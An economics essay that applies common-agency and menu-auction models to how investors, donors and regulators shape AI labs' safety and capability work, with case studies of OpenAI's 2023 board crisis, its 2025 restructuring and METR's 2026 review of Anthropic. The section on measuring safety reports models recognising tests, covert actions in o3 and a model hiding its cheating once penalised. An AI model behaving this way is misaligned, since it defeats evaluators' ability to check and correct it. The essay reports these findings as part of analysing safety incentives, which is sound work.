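On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and said that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the directors had no shares in the company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Investors had almost no formal influence over the decision.

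Within three days of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had offered to hire him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the board resigned, and they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Microsoft's offer to the staff seems to have mattered a great deal, although Microsoft never had to carry it out. It made the staff's threat to leave believable. In the menu auction, the investor's offer for a race similarly makes the donor pay, even though the investor's offer is never paid. But Microsoft made its offer to the employees rather than to the directors, who had the decision. The standard model misses this way of putting pressure on a board because it treats the lab as a single agent. A director with no shares may be impossible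 to bribe but still have to give in if nearly everyone else is about to leave.

Money may also have influenced the employees directly. They were expecting to sell shares at a valuation reported to be about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt while Altman was out. However, loyalty to Altman would also explain the letter, as would anger at a board that gave almost no reasons for removing him. The directors may have decided that moving the whole lab to Microsoft would not advance their mission. These explanations all predict the same outcome, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

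The crisis shows that employees and a large partner could reverse a decision by those who formally controlled OpenAI. It is weak evidence about racing, because it doesn't show that they did so to make OpenAI go faster. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about safety or the pace of development.

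### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

The offers were easier to see in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could halve a planned $40 billion investment if this didn't happen by the end of the year. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have gone to court to block the change.

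In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the part of its restructuring plan that would have freed the business from the nonprofit's control. It completed the restructuring in October. The business became a public benefit corporation, and investors got ordinary shares with no cap on their profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors and received a stake of about 26%. That percentage has probably fallen, because OpenAI has sold more shares since then, but the Foundation's power over the board comes from special rights that don't depend on the size of its stake.

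This looks like the measured schedule in the two-party example, a compromise that neither side would have chosen alone. SoftBank's money clearly mattered, since it came with a deadline that OpenAI met. The attorneys general fit the model less well. An investor can outbid a rival, but SoftBank could not have bought the right to break charity law by doubling its investment. The attorneys general are probably better described as removing an action from OpenAI's list than as bidding against SoftBank. OpenAI also faced public criticism and a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of its founders, either of which may have made it more willing to compromise.

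The attorneys general also obtained commitments from OpenAI that benefit people who had made no offer. The directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. In the model, this rule sets every αᵢ to zero for those questions. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of an AI model it considers unsafe. The effect of these measures depends on who decides what counts as a safety question, because a release date is also a commercial question. The boards of the Foundation and the business also had almost the same members when the restructuring took effect.

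Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation gets richer when its company's value rises. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and its charitable budget depends on that value. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion that it could have spent on its other causes. The Foundation has far more wealth than a donor would need to outbid the investor in the example, but most of it is in shares of the company it is supposed to restrain.

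## Unobserved effort and safety work that is hard to measure

In a menu auction, a donor that pays for full testing can see whether the lab did it. A real donor would see a test report and perhaps a year without accidents, and a lab that had worked half as hard might have produced both. Economists call hidden effort of this kind moral hazard. (The lab may also know things before it signs anything, which is a separate problem; see "Private information, secret terms and staged funding".)

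The July 1986 paper *Common Agency* studies the case where the principals cannot observe the agent's effort. The game is like a menu auction, except that each principal offers a payment for each possible result instead of each action.

### The cheapest way to get the wrong effort

The principals together pay the least that would get the lab to make whatever effort it ends up making. Bernheim and Whinston prove this by noting that any principal can offset the others' offers. If the others promise the lab 5 for a good result, a principal that prefers a total of 3 can charge the lab 2. So if the combined offer cost more than necessary, any principal could replace it with a cheaper one that produced the same effort, and keep the saving.

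Independent principals usually fail to get the best action from the lab. Bernheim and Whinston found that they succeed only if a united group could get that action at the same cost whether or not it could observe the lab's effort. That is possible if the lab is risk-neutral, is indifferent between actions, or would choose the principals' preferred action for a flat fee. Otherwise, the principals have to motivate a cautious lab by exposing it to risk, and pay it for bearing that risk. Independent principals then do worse than a united group would.

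The proof assumes that the lab adjusts its effort smoothly when its pay changes. If the lab has only a few very different options, the one a united group would choose can still be the outcome, provided it is sufficiently better than the others. Whether to test a model at all might be such a choice, but how carefully to test it is not.

Suppose that each unit of measured safety is worth 10 to a donor and nothing to an investor, and that together they pay the lab a net 2.5 per unit. Either of them could change that total, so in equilibrium neither can want to change it. Bernheim and Whinston's proof shows that the donor must then offer 6.25 per unit and the investor must charge the lab 3.75. The donor keeps 10 − 6.25 = 3.75 per unit and the investor also gets 3.75, so each has half of the 7.5 that remains after paying the lab.

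In this example, the investor's charge makes the lab's income steadier and its work lighter, so the lab accepts less money overall. The investor does not object to safety itself.

With J principals, each ends up with 1/J of an improvement's total value to them, but a principal that raises the lab's pay to get more effort bears the whole extra cost. Bernheim and Whinston showed that effort is then lower than the principals would choose if they acted together, as long as getting more effort means exposing the lab to more risk.

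### A formula for incentive strength

Avinash Dixit derived a version of this result that is easy to calculate, using the linear model of effort that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had made standard. Lefebvre and Martimort (2023), in *Reform for Sale*, trace the result to work Dixit published in 1996. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), the lecture notes for Dixit's Princeton course *Economics of Uncertainty*, gives a full derivation.

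The lab chooses an effort e, which costs it ke²/2, where the cost curvature k is how quickly extra effort becomes more expensive. The measured result is e plus random noise with variance σ². Principal i values each unit of the result at bᵢ and offers the lab a fixed sum plus sᵢ per unit. The per-unit payments from all principals add up to s, the incentive strength. The lab dislikes risk, so uncertainty in its pay is equivalent to a cost of rσ²s²/2, where r measures risk aversion.

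1. An extra unit of effort earns the lab s and costs it ke, so it chooses e = s/k.
2. Each principal sets its fixed sum so that the lab is only just willing to take part. If the principal's offer exposes the lab to more risk, the principal has to compensate the lab for it.
3. Principal i therefore raises sᵢ until bᵢ − sᵢ = r·k·σ²·s. The left side is what the principal still gains from one more unit of the result, and the right side is the cost of the added risk.
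4. Adding this equation up over n principals gives b − s = n·r·k·σ²·s, where b is the sum of the bᵢ. Hence

s = b / (1 + n·r·k·σ²).

A united group would count the cost of risk once, but n independent principals each count all of it.

Suppose the lab does two independent kinds of work, capability and safety, and a unit of either is worth a total of 10 to the principals. Capability is easier to measure, so r·k·σ² is 0.1 for capability and 1.5 for safety.

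| Number of principals | Capability incentive | Safety incentive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

If the principals could see effort, both incentives would be 10. A single principal already favours capability because rewarding it exposes the lab to less risk than rewarding safety. Splitting the same benefit among four principals weakens both incentives but more than doubles the ratio of the capability incentive to the safety incentive. With very many principals, the ratio would approach 15 (1.5 divided by 0.1).

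Both incentives fall because the total benefit stays at 10. If each new principal added a benefit of 10 for each kind of work, four principals would produce a capability incentive of 28.6 and a safety incentive of 5.7. Both are stronger than with one principal, but the ratio is still 5. Adding backers can therefore increase safety work while also increasing the imbalance between capability and safety work.

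### Who weakens the safety incentive

If the donor is the only one of the four that values safety, then under the formula it offers 7.9 per unit while the other three each charge the lab 2.1. Dixit points out a simple remedy in his notes. If the others can't see the safety result, or a rule forbids them to base payments on it, only the donor's offer remains and the incentive returns to 4.0.

No published deal with a frontier lab charges it for a good safety result, so the other principals don't seem to be cancelling a donor's incentive in this way. But if all four principals value safety at 2.5 each, each offers the lab only 0.36, which is too little because each ignores the benefit to the others. A ban on charges would change nothing in that case, because nobody is charging the lab.

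### How far to trust the formula

The example assumes that everyone sees the same results, that pay is linear in those results, and that the lab must accept all the offers or none. The last assumption suits regulators better than investors. Lefebvre and Martimort derive the same formula for an agent that can accept some offers and refuse others, but only when r·k·σ² is below 1 and the principals place similar values on the result.

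The safety figure of 1.5 is outside that range. Above 1, the added risk of a further bonus outweighs its value to the lab, so the lab may prefer to turn some offers down. The tilt towards capability doesn't depend on this extreme value, though. With a figure of 0.9, the safety incentive would still fall from 5.3 to 2.2 as the number of principals rose from one to four, and the ratio would rise from 1.7 to 3.3.

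When principals have very different stakes, one of them can be left without a contract. In one of Lefebvre and Martimort's examples, a result is worth 1 to one principal and 5 to another, and r·k·σ² is 0.5. Under the formula, the first charges the agent 0.5 and the second offers 3.5. This isn't an equilibrium under delegated agency, because the second could raise its offer slightly and the agent would drop the first, so only the second ends up dealing with the agent.

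It is also unclear whether noise weakens incentives at all. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2002) pointed out that the data often don't show the predicted pattern. Employers in uncertain businesses may not know what their workers should be doing, so they let the workers decide and pay for results. A donor that can't tell which safety research will work might do the same. The formula is therefore better for describing one pressure on a lab than for predicting its contracts.

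### When safety and capability compete for staff

The assumption that tasks are independent is unlikely to hold for a lab, because an engineer who spends the week on safety tests doesn't spend it on training, and the tests use computing power that training could have used. Dixit's notes represent the interaction between tasks with a number θ, which is positive if doing more of one task makes the other harder and negative if it makes the other easier.

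The next table extends the notes' formula to four principals, with the same benefits and noise as before and k set to 1. It shows effort rather than incentive strength.

| | One principal: capability | One principal: safety | Four principals: capability | Four principals: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks help each other (θ = −0.2) | 11.5 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 3.3 |
| Independent tasks (θ = 0) | 9.1 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
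| Tasks compete (θ = 0.2) | 7.5 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.2 |

With four principals and even mild competition between the tasks, safety work almost disappears. The four still offer 1.4 per unit of safety work, nearly as much as when the tasks are independent, but they offer 6.0 per unit of capability work, so the lab moves its people to capability. A donor that looked only at its own contract wouldn't see this problem.

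Real safety work probably belongs in more than one row. Making a model follow instructions reliably helps to sell it, so that work may complement capability work. A three-month delay for outside testing competes directly with capability work. The notes recommend giving an agent tasks that help each other and assigning competing tasks to somebody else. For a lab, that would mean paying an outside organisation to do the testing, but the lab would still have to give the testers access and act on what they found.

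*Incentives in Common Agency* proposes making monitoring depend on results as another way to make competing tasks support each other. For example, a lab that reached a capability target might qualify for a safety audit with a bonus attached. Good safety work would then be worth more to a lab that was also doing well on capability. The scheme works only if the lab's risk aversion falls quickly enough as it gets richer.

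### Is safety really harder to measure?

The noise σ² includes everything that affects the result other than the lab's effort. Revenue is easy to audit, but it also depends on rivals, prices and the supply of chips, so it is a noisier measure of the lab's work on capability than its precision suggests.

Capability tests measure the work more directly, but they have large errors too. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the length of software task OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete half the time was 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95% interval from about one hour to four and a half hours. The interval is wide, but anyone can at least check whether a program works.

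Accidents are a far worse measure of safety work. Suppose careful testing cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% a year to 1%. A careless lab then has a 98% chance of a year without an accident, and a careful one 99%. A donor that paid for accident-free years would therefore pay the careless lab almost as often as the careful one, and it would take roughly 800 years of records to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

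Labs can instead test for dangerous behaviour before a release, but a model may notice the test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated audits. The same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also reasoned more often about being in a test, and that reasoning made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the tests, and nobody knows how much. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models had become better at telling tests from real use.

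Rewarding a good safety score can also make the score less reliable. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without saying so. A lab under pressure to show clean reasoning could unintentionally produce the same effect.

This evidence supports the assumption that safety is harder to measure, but it doesn't show whether 0.1 and 1.5 are realistic figures. It also suggests that random noise is only part of the problem. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, repeating the test won't reveal the error.

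Dixit's notes have a separate result for scores that an agent can raise without doing what the principal wants. Suppose safety is worth 10 per unit and the lab can raise its safety score by real work or by polishing its performance on the test. If both raise the score equally fast, the best incentive for a single principal to offer is 5. If polishing raises it twice as fast as real work, the best incentive is 2. These results hold even if the score has no random noise and the lab is risk-neutral.

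A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's. According to the notes, the principal should reward both results and put more weight on the less noisy one, even if it cares about only one of them for its own sake. Two equally noisy tests would halve the safety figure in the example from 1.5 to 0.75. The incentive with four principals would then rise from 1.4 to 2.5, the same as with two principals and a single test. An outside evaluator that uses different methods from the lab's own team might therefore raise the incentive as much as getting four backers to form two pairs.

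The known conditions in investors' contracts are all easy to verify. This could be because safety work is hard to measure, or because the investors don't value safety enough to pay for it.

### A lab that doesn't mind risk

A company as rich as Anthropic may hardly care that a bonus is uncertain. If its risk aversion, r, is zero, the formula gives both tasks an incentive of 10, however many principals there are. The lab's managers may be more cautious, since a failure could cost them their jobs, but an explanation that relied entirely on their caution would be weak.

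Lefebvre and Martimort reach a similar conclusion without assuming risk aversion. Their agent is a politician whose effort determines the probability that a reform passes. For a lab, the equivalent of passing a reform could be meeting a safety target, such as building a defence that outside testers fail to break.

Competition among the principals is efficient if payments can be negative. Each principal promises the lab the full amount that success is worth to that principal, minus a fixed charge. But the lab then owes its principals money when it fails. Lefebvre and Martimort think a politician would refuse to pay, and a lab whose research had just failed might refuse too.

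If payments can't be negative, the principals can only reward success. Suppose the lab succeeds with probability e, where e is its effort, and that this effort costs it e²/2μ, so a higher μ lowers that cost. The lab chooses e so that e/μ equals the total reward for success. Its expected income is then e²/μ, twice the cost of its effort. The lab keeps the difference as a rent because the principals can't punish it for failing.

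A principal that wants more effort has to increase this rent, since the larger reward also goes to successes that would have happened anyway. Each principal weighs that cost against its own benefit only. With n equal principals and a total benefit of B, the result is

e = μB / (1 + n).

If μB is 0.8, the ideal effort gives an 80% chance of meeting the target. Principals acting together would accept 40% to limit the rent, and four acting independently would get 16%.

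In this version, risk-neutrality removes the tilt towards capability but does not remove the free-riding. The tilt returns if safety tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a test passes 90% of good defences and 10% of bad ones, and the principals pay whenever the lab passes. Lefebvre and Martimort don't cover this case, but adding it to their model gives e = (μB − 0.125n) / (1 + n).

| | Ideal | United group | Four independent principals |
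|---|---|---|---|
| Target that everyone can verify | 80% | 40% | 16% |
| Target judged by the faulty test | 80% | 34% | 6% |

The faulty test lowers effort by about 6 percentage points when the principals act as a united group, but with four independent principals it removes more than half of the remaining effort. Under this test the lab is sometimes paid for bad work, so each principal is less willing to raise its reward. If capability work resembles the first row and safety work the second, adding principals shifts effort towards capability even in a lab that is indifferent to risk.

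Some principals pay nothing in this model. If two of them want the same result, the one with the smaller stake contributes only if it values the result more than half as much as the other does. A donor that valued a safety target at 4 would leave the whole cost to a government that valued it at 10. Lefebvre and Martimort also show that dividing a benefit equally between two principals reduces effort by a third compared with giving it all to one. For safety work, one committed payer may be better than several that care moderately.

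A donor that wants a delay has a harder problem, because it must also pay when the lab would have been late anyway. Suppose an investor gains 1 if the lab releases a model by a deadline, and μ is again 0.8. With only the investor paying, the lab meets the deadline 40% of the time. A donor that rewarded lateness would therefore have to pay for the 60% of cases in which the lab would already have missed the deadline, so it offers nothing unless a delay is worth more than 0.75 to it. If a delay is worth 0.7, the ideal chance of an on-time release is 24%, but the chance stays at 40% because the donor doesn't pay.

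Regulators can avoid this restriction because they can penalize failure. A fine for missing a safety target encourages effort without giving the lab a rent, as long as the fine needed is within the legal limit. But a fine based on a faulty test would sometimes punish good work, so regulators need good measurement as much as donors do.

### Getting the principals to act as one

The simplest solution would be for the principals to merge. If four principals merged into one, the lab's chance of meeting the verifiable target would rise from 16% to 40%. Lefebvre and Martimort take the many coalitions among real lobbies as a sign that such problems are common, since lobbies would have much less reason to cooperate in a frictionless model.

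If the principals can't combine, Bernheim and Whinston suggest bringing in a risk-neutral outsider, who could make payments to the principals rather than to the lab. The outsider would pay each principal what the others gain from a good result, minus a share of the lab's pay, and recover the money through fixed charges.

The four principals each value a unit of safety at 2.5. If the outsider pays each of them another 4.5 per unit of measured safety, a measured unit is worth 7 to each principal and 28 to all four. The formula then gives an incentive for the lab of 28 / (1 + 4 × 1.5) = 4.0, the same as a united group would choose.

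The outsider must not deal directly with the lab. It pays out 18 for every unit of safety, so it would gain by charging the lab for good results. If it could, it would become a fifth principal with a benefit of −18, bringing the total benefit back to 10. The incentive would then fall to 10 / (1 + 5 × 1.5) = 1.2, which is worse than the 1.4 the four principals had without help.

One of the original principals could take the outsider's place if it gave up its own dealings with the lab. A government might do this by paying investors and cloud partners for the lab's safety results. It would then have to stop rewarding or fining the lab for those results, which few governments would accept.

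Bernheim and Whinston also suggest using an intermediary. The principals make their offers to the intermediary, and only the intermediary pays the lab. Because the intermediary is indifferent to risk, the principals can promise it the full 10 per unit without compensating it for uncertainty. It then offers the lab 4.0, as a united group of principals would, and bears the remaining risk. A jointly financed safety fund could work like this if it were large enough to absorb its losses.

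The intermediary also fails if the principals can still pay the lab directly. Each principal would again have a reason to adjust the lab's total incentive in its own favor, and the fund would become one more principal. Payments among principals that can all deal with the lab don't change the outcome, because they leave the principals' total benefit the same.

A cloud partner that sells a lab its chips has to keep dealing with the lab. A contract could forbid the partner to base its prices on safety results, and that would be enough if safety work and the lab's other tasks were independent. If the tasks compete for the lab's effort, the partner can still weaken the fund's incentive for safety work by giving the lab a discount for training its next model sooner.

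## Private information, secret terms and staged funding

Before anyone makes it an offer, a lab usually knows more than its backers about what three months of testing would cost, how risky its next model is and how fast its research is moving. Hidden effort causes problems after the lab signs a contract, but hidden knowledge causes them earlier, because a low-cost lab can hold out for the same payment as a high-cost one.

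### A cost that only the lab knows

Martimort and Stole rebuilt the menu auction around this problem. Their game has three steps.

1. The lab learns its cost θ, which economists call its type. The principals know only how likely each value is. F(θ) is the probability that the cost is θ or lower, and f(θ) is the density at θ.
2. Each principal offers a payment for every amount q of a shared action, such as months of safety testing. The lab can refuse any offer, so no payment is negative.
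3. The lab picks the amount that leaves it with the most money.

To get slightly more testing from a lab with cost θ, a principal has to pay more, and any lab with a lower cost can then collect the extra money by acting as if its cost were θ. The profit a lab makes this way is an information rent. An extra month of testing is worth sᵢ to principal i, but only sᵢ − F(θ)/f(θ) after allowing for the added rent. If that figure is negative, the principal doesn't try to influence a lab with that cost.

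Martimort and Stole proved that the lab acts as if one decision-maker were maximising the lab's own payoff plus all these reduced values. With known costs and truthful offers, the sum would contain the principals' full values, and the result would be efficient. Here each principal subtracts F(θ)/f(θ) separately, so the distortions add up.

Suppose two donors each value a month of testing at 2. Testing for q months costs the lab θq + q²/2, so one more month costs it about θ + q. Every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so F(θ)/f(θ) equals θ.

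- If the donors knew θ, the lab would test until 4 = θ + q, which gives q = 4 − θ.
- If they didn't know θ but acted as one, the condition would be 4 − θ = θ + q, which gives q = 4 − 2θ.
- If they act independently, it is 2(2 − θ) = θ + q, which gives q = 4 − 3θ.

A lab with the highest cost therefore tests for three months if the donors know its cost, two if they don't know it but cooperate, and one if they neither know it nor cooperate. The lowest-cost lab tests for four months in every case. The average joint surplus is 6.17 in the first case, 6.00 in the second and 5.50 in the third.

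The donors are worse off overall when they don't cooperate. If the lab with the highest cost just breaks even, the average rent falls from 1.33 with cooperation to 1.00 without it. But the donors' combined net benefit also falls, from 4.67 to 4.50, because the testing they lose is worth more to them than the rent they save. Martimort and Stole compare this to the tragedy of the commons. Each donor cuts its own payment to save on rent and ignores what the other donor loses when the lab tests less.

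The game also has equilibria in which the donors pay for only some amounts of testing. In one, they pay for two months or three but for nothing in between, so a lab that would have tested for two and a half months has to choose one or the other. The lab earns less in these equilibria than in the smooth one, so it has a reason to ask for payment by the month.

### Several donors who want the same thing

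The next table keeps the total value of a month at 4 and divides it equally among more donors. It shows months of testing.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors know the cost | 4 | 3.75 | 3.5 | 3 |
| One donor | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Two donors | 4 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Four donors | 4 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Eight donors | 4 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |

With a very large number of donors, testing would disappear at every cost above zero, because each donor's stake would be too small to justify the rent it would have to leave to the lab.

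Finding more donors can still increase testing. A third donor that also valued a month at 2 would raise testing from 4 − 3θ to 6 − 4θ, so the highest-cost lab would test for two months instead of one, though it would test for five if the donors knew its cost. Testing falls when a given amount of concern is split among more parties. Several governments that want the same test before a release would probably get more of it if one of them negotiated for all.

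Unequal donors also do better than equal ones. If one donor valued a month at 3.5 and the other at 0.5, the highest-cost lab would test for a month and a half. The small donor would drop out once θ passed 0.5, leaving the lab with a single backer even though no contract required exclusivity. Martimort and Stole (2015), in *Menu Auctions and Influence Games with Private Information*, found a related effect. When one principal comes to care more, influence in that principal's direction grows, but other principals who want the same thing contribute less.

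### Backers who want opposite things

Private information has a different effect when the principals disagree. Martimort and Stole give the example of a legislator who divides a budget between two groups. The same numbers could apply to a lab that divides its computing power between safety research, which a donor wants, and training its next model, which an investor wants.

Suppose the two backers value each extra percentage point equally, so their interests cancel out and the efficient division is the one the lab prefers. Let the lab's preferred share for safety be ½ − θ, with every θ between −½ and ½ equally likely. If only the lab knows θ, the equilibrium share is ½ − 3θ, cut off at 0% and 100%.

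| Safety share the lab prefers | Safety share after both backers bid |
|---|---|
| 70% | 100% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% |

The donor concentrates its money on labs that already lean towards safety, because if it offered more to reluctant labs, the willing ones would claim that money too. The investor likewise concentrates its money on labs that lean its way. A lab with a slight lean therefore gets a strong incentive from the backer it agrees with and a weak one from the other. Two thirds of the possible labs end up at either extreme, though the average share is still 50%.

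If this carries over to real labs, a lab with a mild preference for speed could end up racing even when the donor is as rich and as committed as the investor. The two backers could prevent this by agreeing to offer nothing, since the lab would then follow its own preference. But the result depends on every percentage point being worth the same. A donor that cared far more about the first safety team than the tenth would try harder to keep the lab from dropping safety research altogether.

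### What the lab learns from its other backers

Donors can also have private information. Martimort and Moreira (2010), in *Common agency and public good provision under asymmetric information*, study two principals who each know only how much they themselves value the public good. The lab's cost is public, but the lab sees both offers and can infer from them how much each donor cares. It can then tell the first donor that the second offered little. Donors protect themselves by paying less for an extra month than it is worth to them.

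Suppose each donor values a month of testing at between 1 and 2, with all values equally likely, and q months of testing cost the lab q²/2. If the donors' values, v₁ and v₂, were public, the lab would test for v₁ + v₂ months. When the values are private, it tests for 1.5(v₁ + v₂) − 2 months in equilibrium. Two donors who each value a month at 2 get the efficient four months. Two who value it at 1.5 get two and a half months instead of three, and two who value it at 1 get one month instead of two.

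A mediator who also had to ask the donors for their values couldn't improve the outcome in this example without making somebody worse off. Martimort and Moreira found that a mediator could help under most other distributions of values, which suggests a role for a government or a large foundation. They also assume that donors who don't pay can't enjoy the result. Nobody can exclude a donor from the benefits of a safer model, so real donors have a further reason to contribute less.

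When there is one principal, economists rely on the revelation principle. Anything the principal can achieve with a complicated contract, it can also achieve by asking the agent for its type and choosing rewards that make an honest answer the agent's best reply. Pavan and Calzolari (2010) explain why this fails with several principals. What the agent wants from one principal then depends on what the others have offered as well as on its type. For example, a lab with a cost of 0.5 would want a different contract from a donor if somebody else were already paying for two months of testing than if nobody were.

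The donor could also ask the lab to describe its other contracts, but those contracts may depend on how the lab describes this one, which creates an infinite regress. Economists usually avoid this by having each principal offer a menu of contracts from which the agent chooses. Pavan and Calzolari propose asking the agent for its type and the contracts it is choosing elsewhere, which covers most cases of practical interest. Menus aren't enough if the principals also have private information. *Common Agency with Informed Principals* (Galperti, 2012) shows that each principal may also need to send the agent a private message, because its menu alone can reveal too much or too little about the principal.

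A donor should ask the lab what other agreements it has signed as well as what testing would cost, but the lab still needs a reason to answer honestly.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

A lab gives up more by waiting when it is progressing faster. If its models are improving twice as fast as before, a three-month delay means losing as much progress as it used to make in six months. METR's access to Anthropic in 2026 is a useful case because outsiders find it hard to judge how fast a lab is progressing.

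Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

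Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace of progress had barely changed, apart from one jump. The internal data on unreleased models make that argument untenable.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to predict whether the acceleration will last. Redaction had been a smaller issue in METR's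 *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four companies. Apart from exceptions noted in that report, none of the companies had withheld anything important to its conclusions.

Anthropic's own account in August was more reassuring. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the company's view that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of Anthropic's report was less definite. It gave a central estimate of slightly less than a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

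The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review and didn't see the redacted evidence. On November 10 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

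The August statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty around it. Nothing public shows that Anthropic did this to stay under the threshold. Still, a lab has reason to look fast to an investor, or to a donor that would have to pay for a delay, and slow to a regulator whose rules apply only above a certain speed. A single published estimate from an outsider makes it harder to give these audiences different impressions.

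The case also exposes a weakness in the theory, which assumes that the lab knows its own type. METR wrote that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Some of what looks like a secret may be something nobody knows yet, which an audit can't uncover.

### How much an audit is worth

In the example with two donors, if an audit reveals only whether the lab's cost is in the upper or lower half of the range, the highest-cost lab tests for two months instead of one. The average surplus rises from 5.50 to 6.00, as much as if the donors had merged. Halving the range removes three quarters of the loss, so even a rough audit can help a lot.

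The donors together gain 0.81 from the audit, while the lab's average rent falls by 0.31. They could compensate the lab and still have 0.5 left to pay the auditors. Labs with costs in the upper half earn more after the audit because the donors pay them for more testing. Those labs have a reason to volunteer for an audit, so donors should be suspicious of a lab that refuses, though less so if it could plausibly reply that an audit might leak its methods to a rival.

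The donors need a range they can believe, not the evidence behind it. METR's published range is therefore useful even with the supporting charts redacted, as long as its readers trust METR. They have to do so even though Anthropic decides whether METR gets this kind of access again. A legislature can compel disclosure instead, and Mowshowitz supports a congressional subpoena of Anthropic. Evidence obtained that way would not depend on the company's goodwill, though Congress would also have to keep it from Anthropic's competitors.

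An audit also has to be recent. A donor could misprice a delay if it relied on a cost estimate made before the lab's research doubled in speed.

### Conditions that other backers can't see

A principal may know how much another has promised without knowing what the developer must do in return. For example, the $35 billion size of Amazon's commitment to OpenAI is public, but the definition of the milestone is not.

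In the example with one investor and one donor, secret terms prevent the donor from knowing which offer is best. The donor values a hold at 9, the measured schedule at 6 and a race at 0. Suppose it knows that the investor will pay 6 on some condition, but not what the condition is. If the measured schedule would meet the condition, the donor can get that schedule by offering a cent for it. If only a race would meet the condition, a cent would have no effect, and the donor's best response would be to pay slightly more than 6 for a hold.

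The donor can prepare for both possibilities by offering two cents for the measured schedule and 6 plus one cent for a hold. If the measured schedule meets the investor's condition, the lab chooses it and the donor keeps almost 6. If not, the lab holds and the donor keeps almost 3. A full offer schedule therefore partly makes up for not knowing the investor's condition, although in the second case the lab doesn't choose the compromise with the highest joint surplus.

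This works only because the donor knows the bid is 6 and can afford to beat it. Amazon's $35 billion buys shares, so an outsider can't tell how much it would have to offer to outbid Amazon.

The donor could also promise to match whatever the investor pays for speed. Martimort and Stole exclude contracts that refer to other contracts, because a principal may not have the information to enforce them. Publishing the terms would make a matching promise possible. The lab might not welcome publication, since it profits from being the only party that has seen every offer.

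### Money that arrives in stages

A backer that pays everything on the first day has nothing left to withhold. Suppose the donor pays 3 at the start for a year of measured development, with no right to a refund. Six months later, a token payment from the investor could get the lab to race for the rest of the year. If the donor paid monthly, the lab would still have the remaining payments to lose. An investor that pays in tranches keeps its influence in the same way, and gains more if it can renegotiate before each payment.

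Staging also lets backers learn about the lab, but the lab may hide what they want to learn, which economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose the lab with a cost of zero in the two-donor example will receive a second round of offers. If it tests for four months in the first round, it reveals its cost, and the donors can then pay it so little that it earns no rent. If it tests for two and a half months, like a lab with a cost of 0.5, it gives up 0.375 now but earns 1.75 in the second round if the donors believe its cost is 0.5. A series of small grants might therefore make a lab less forthcoming than a single large one.

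Without hidden information, competition among principals can stay efficient over time. In *Dynamic Common Agency* (2003), Bergemann and Välimäki let the principals make new offers each period, and the agent's action in one period affects what is possible in the next. The agent still chooses the efficient course if the offers are truthful and reflect each action's present and future value.

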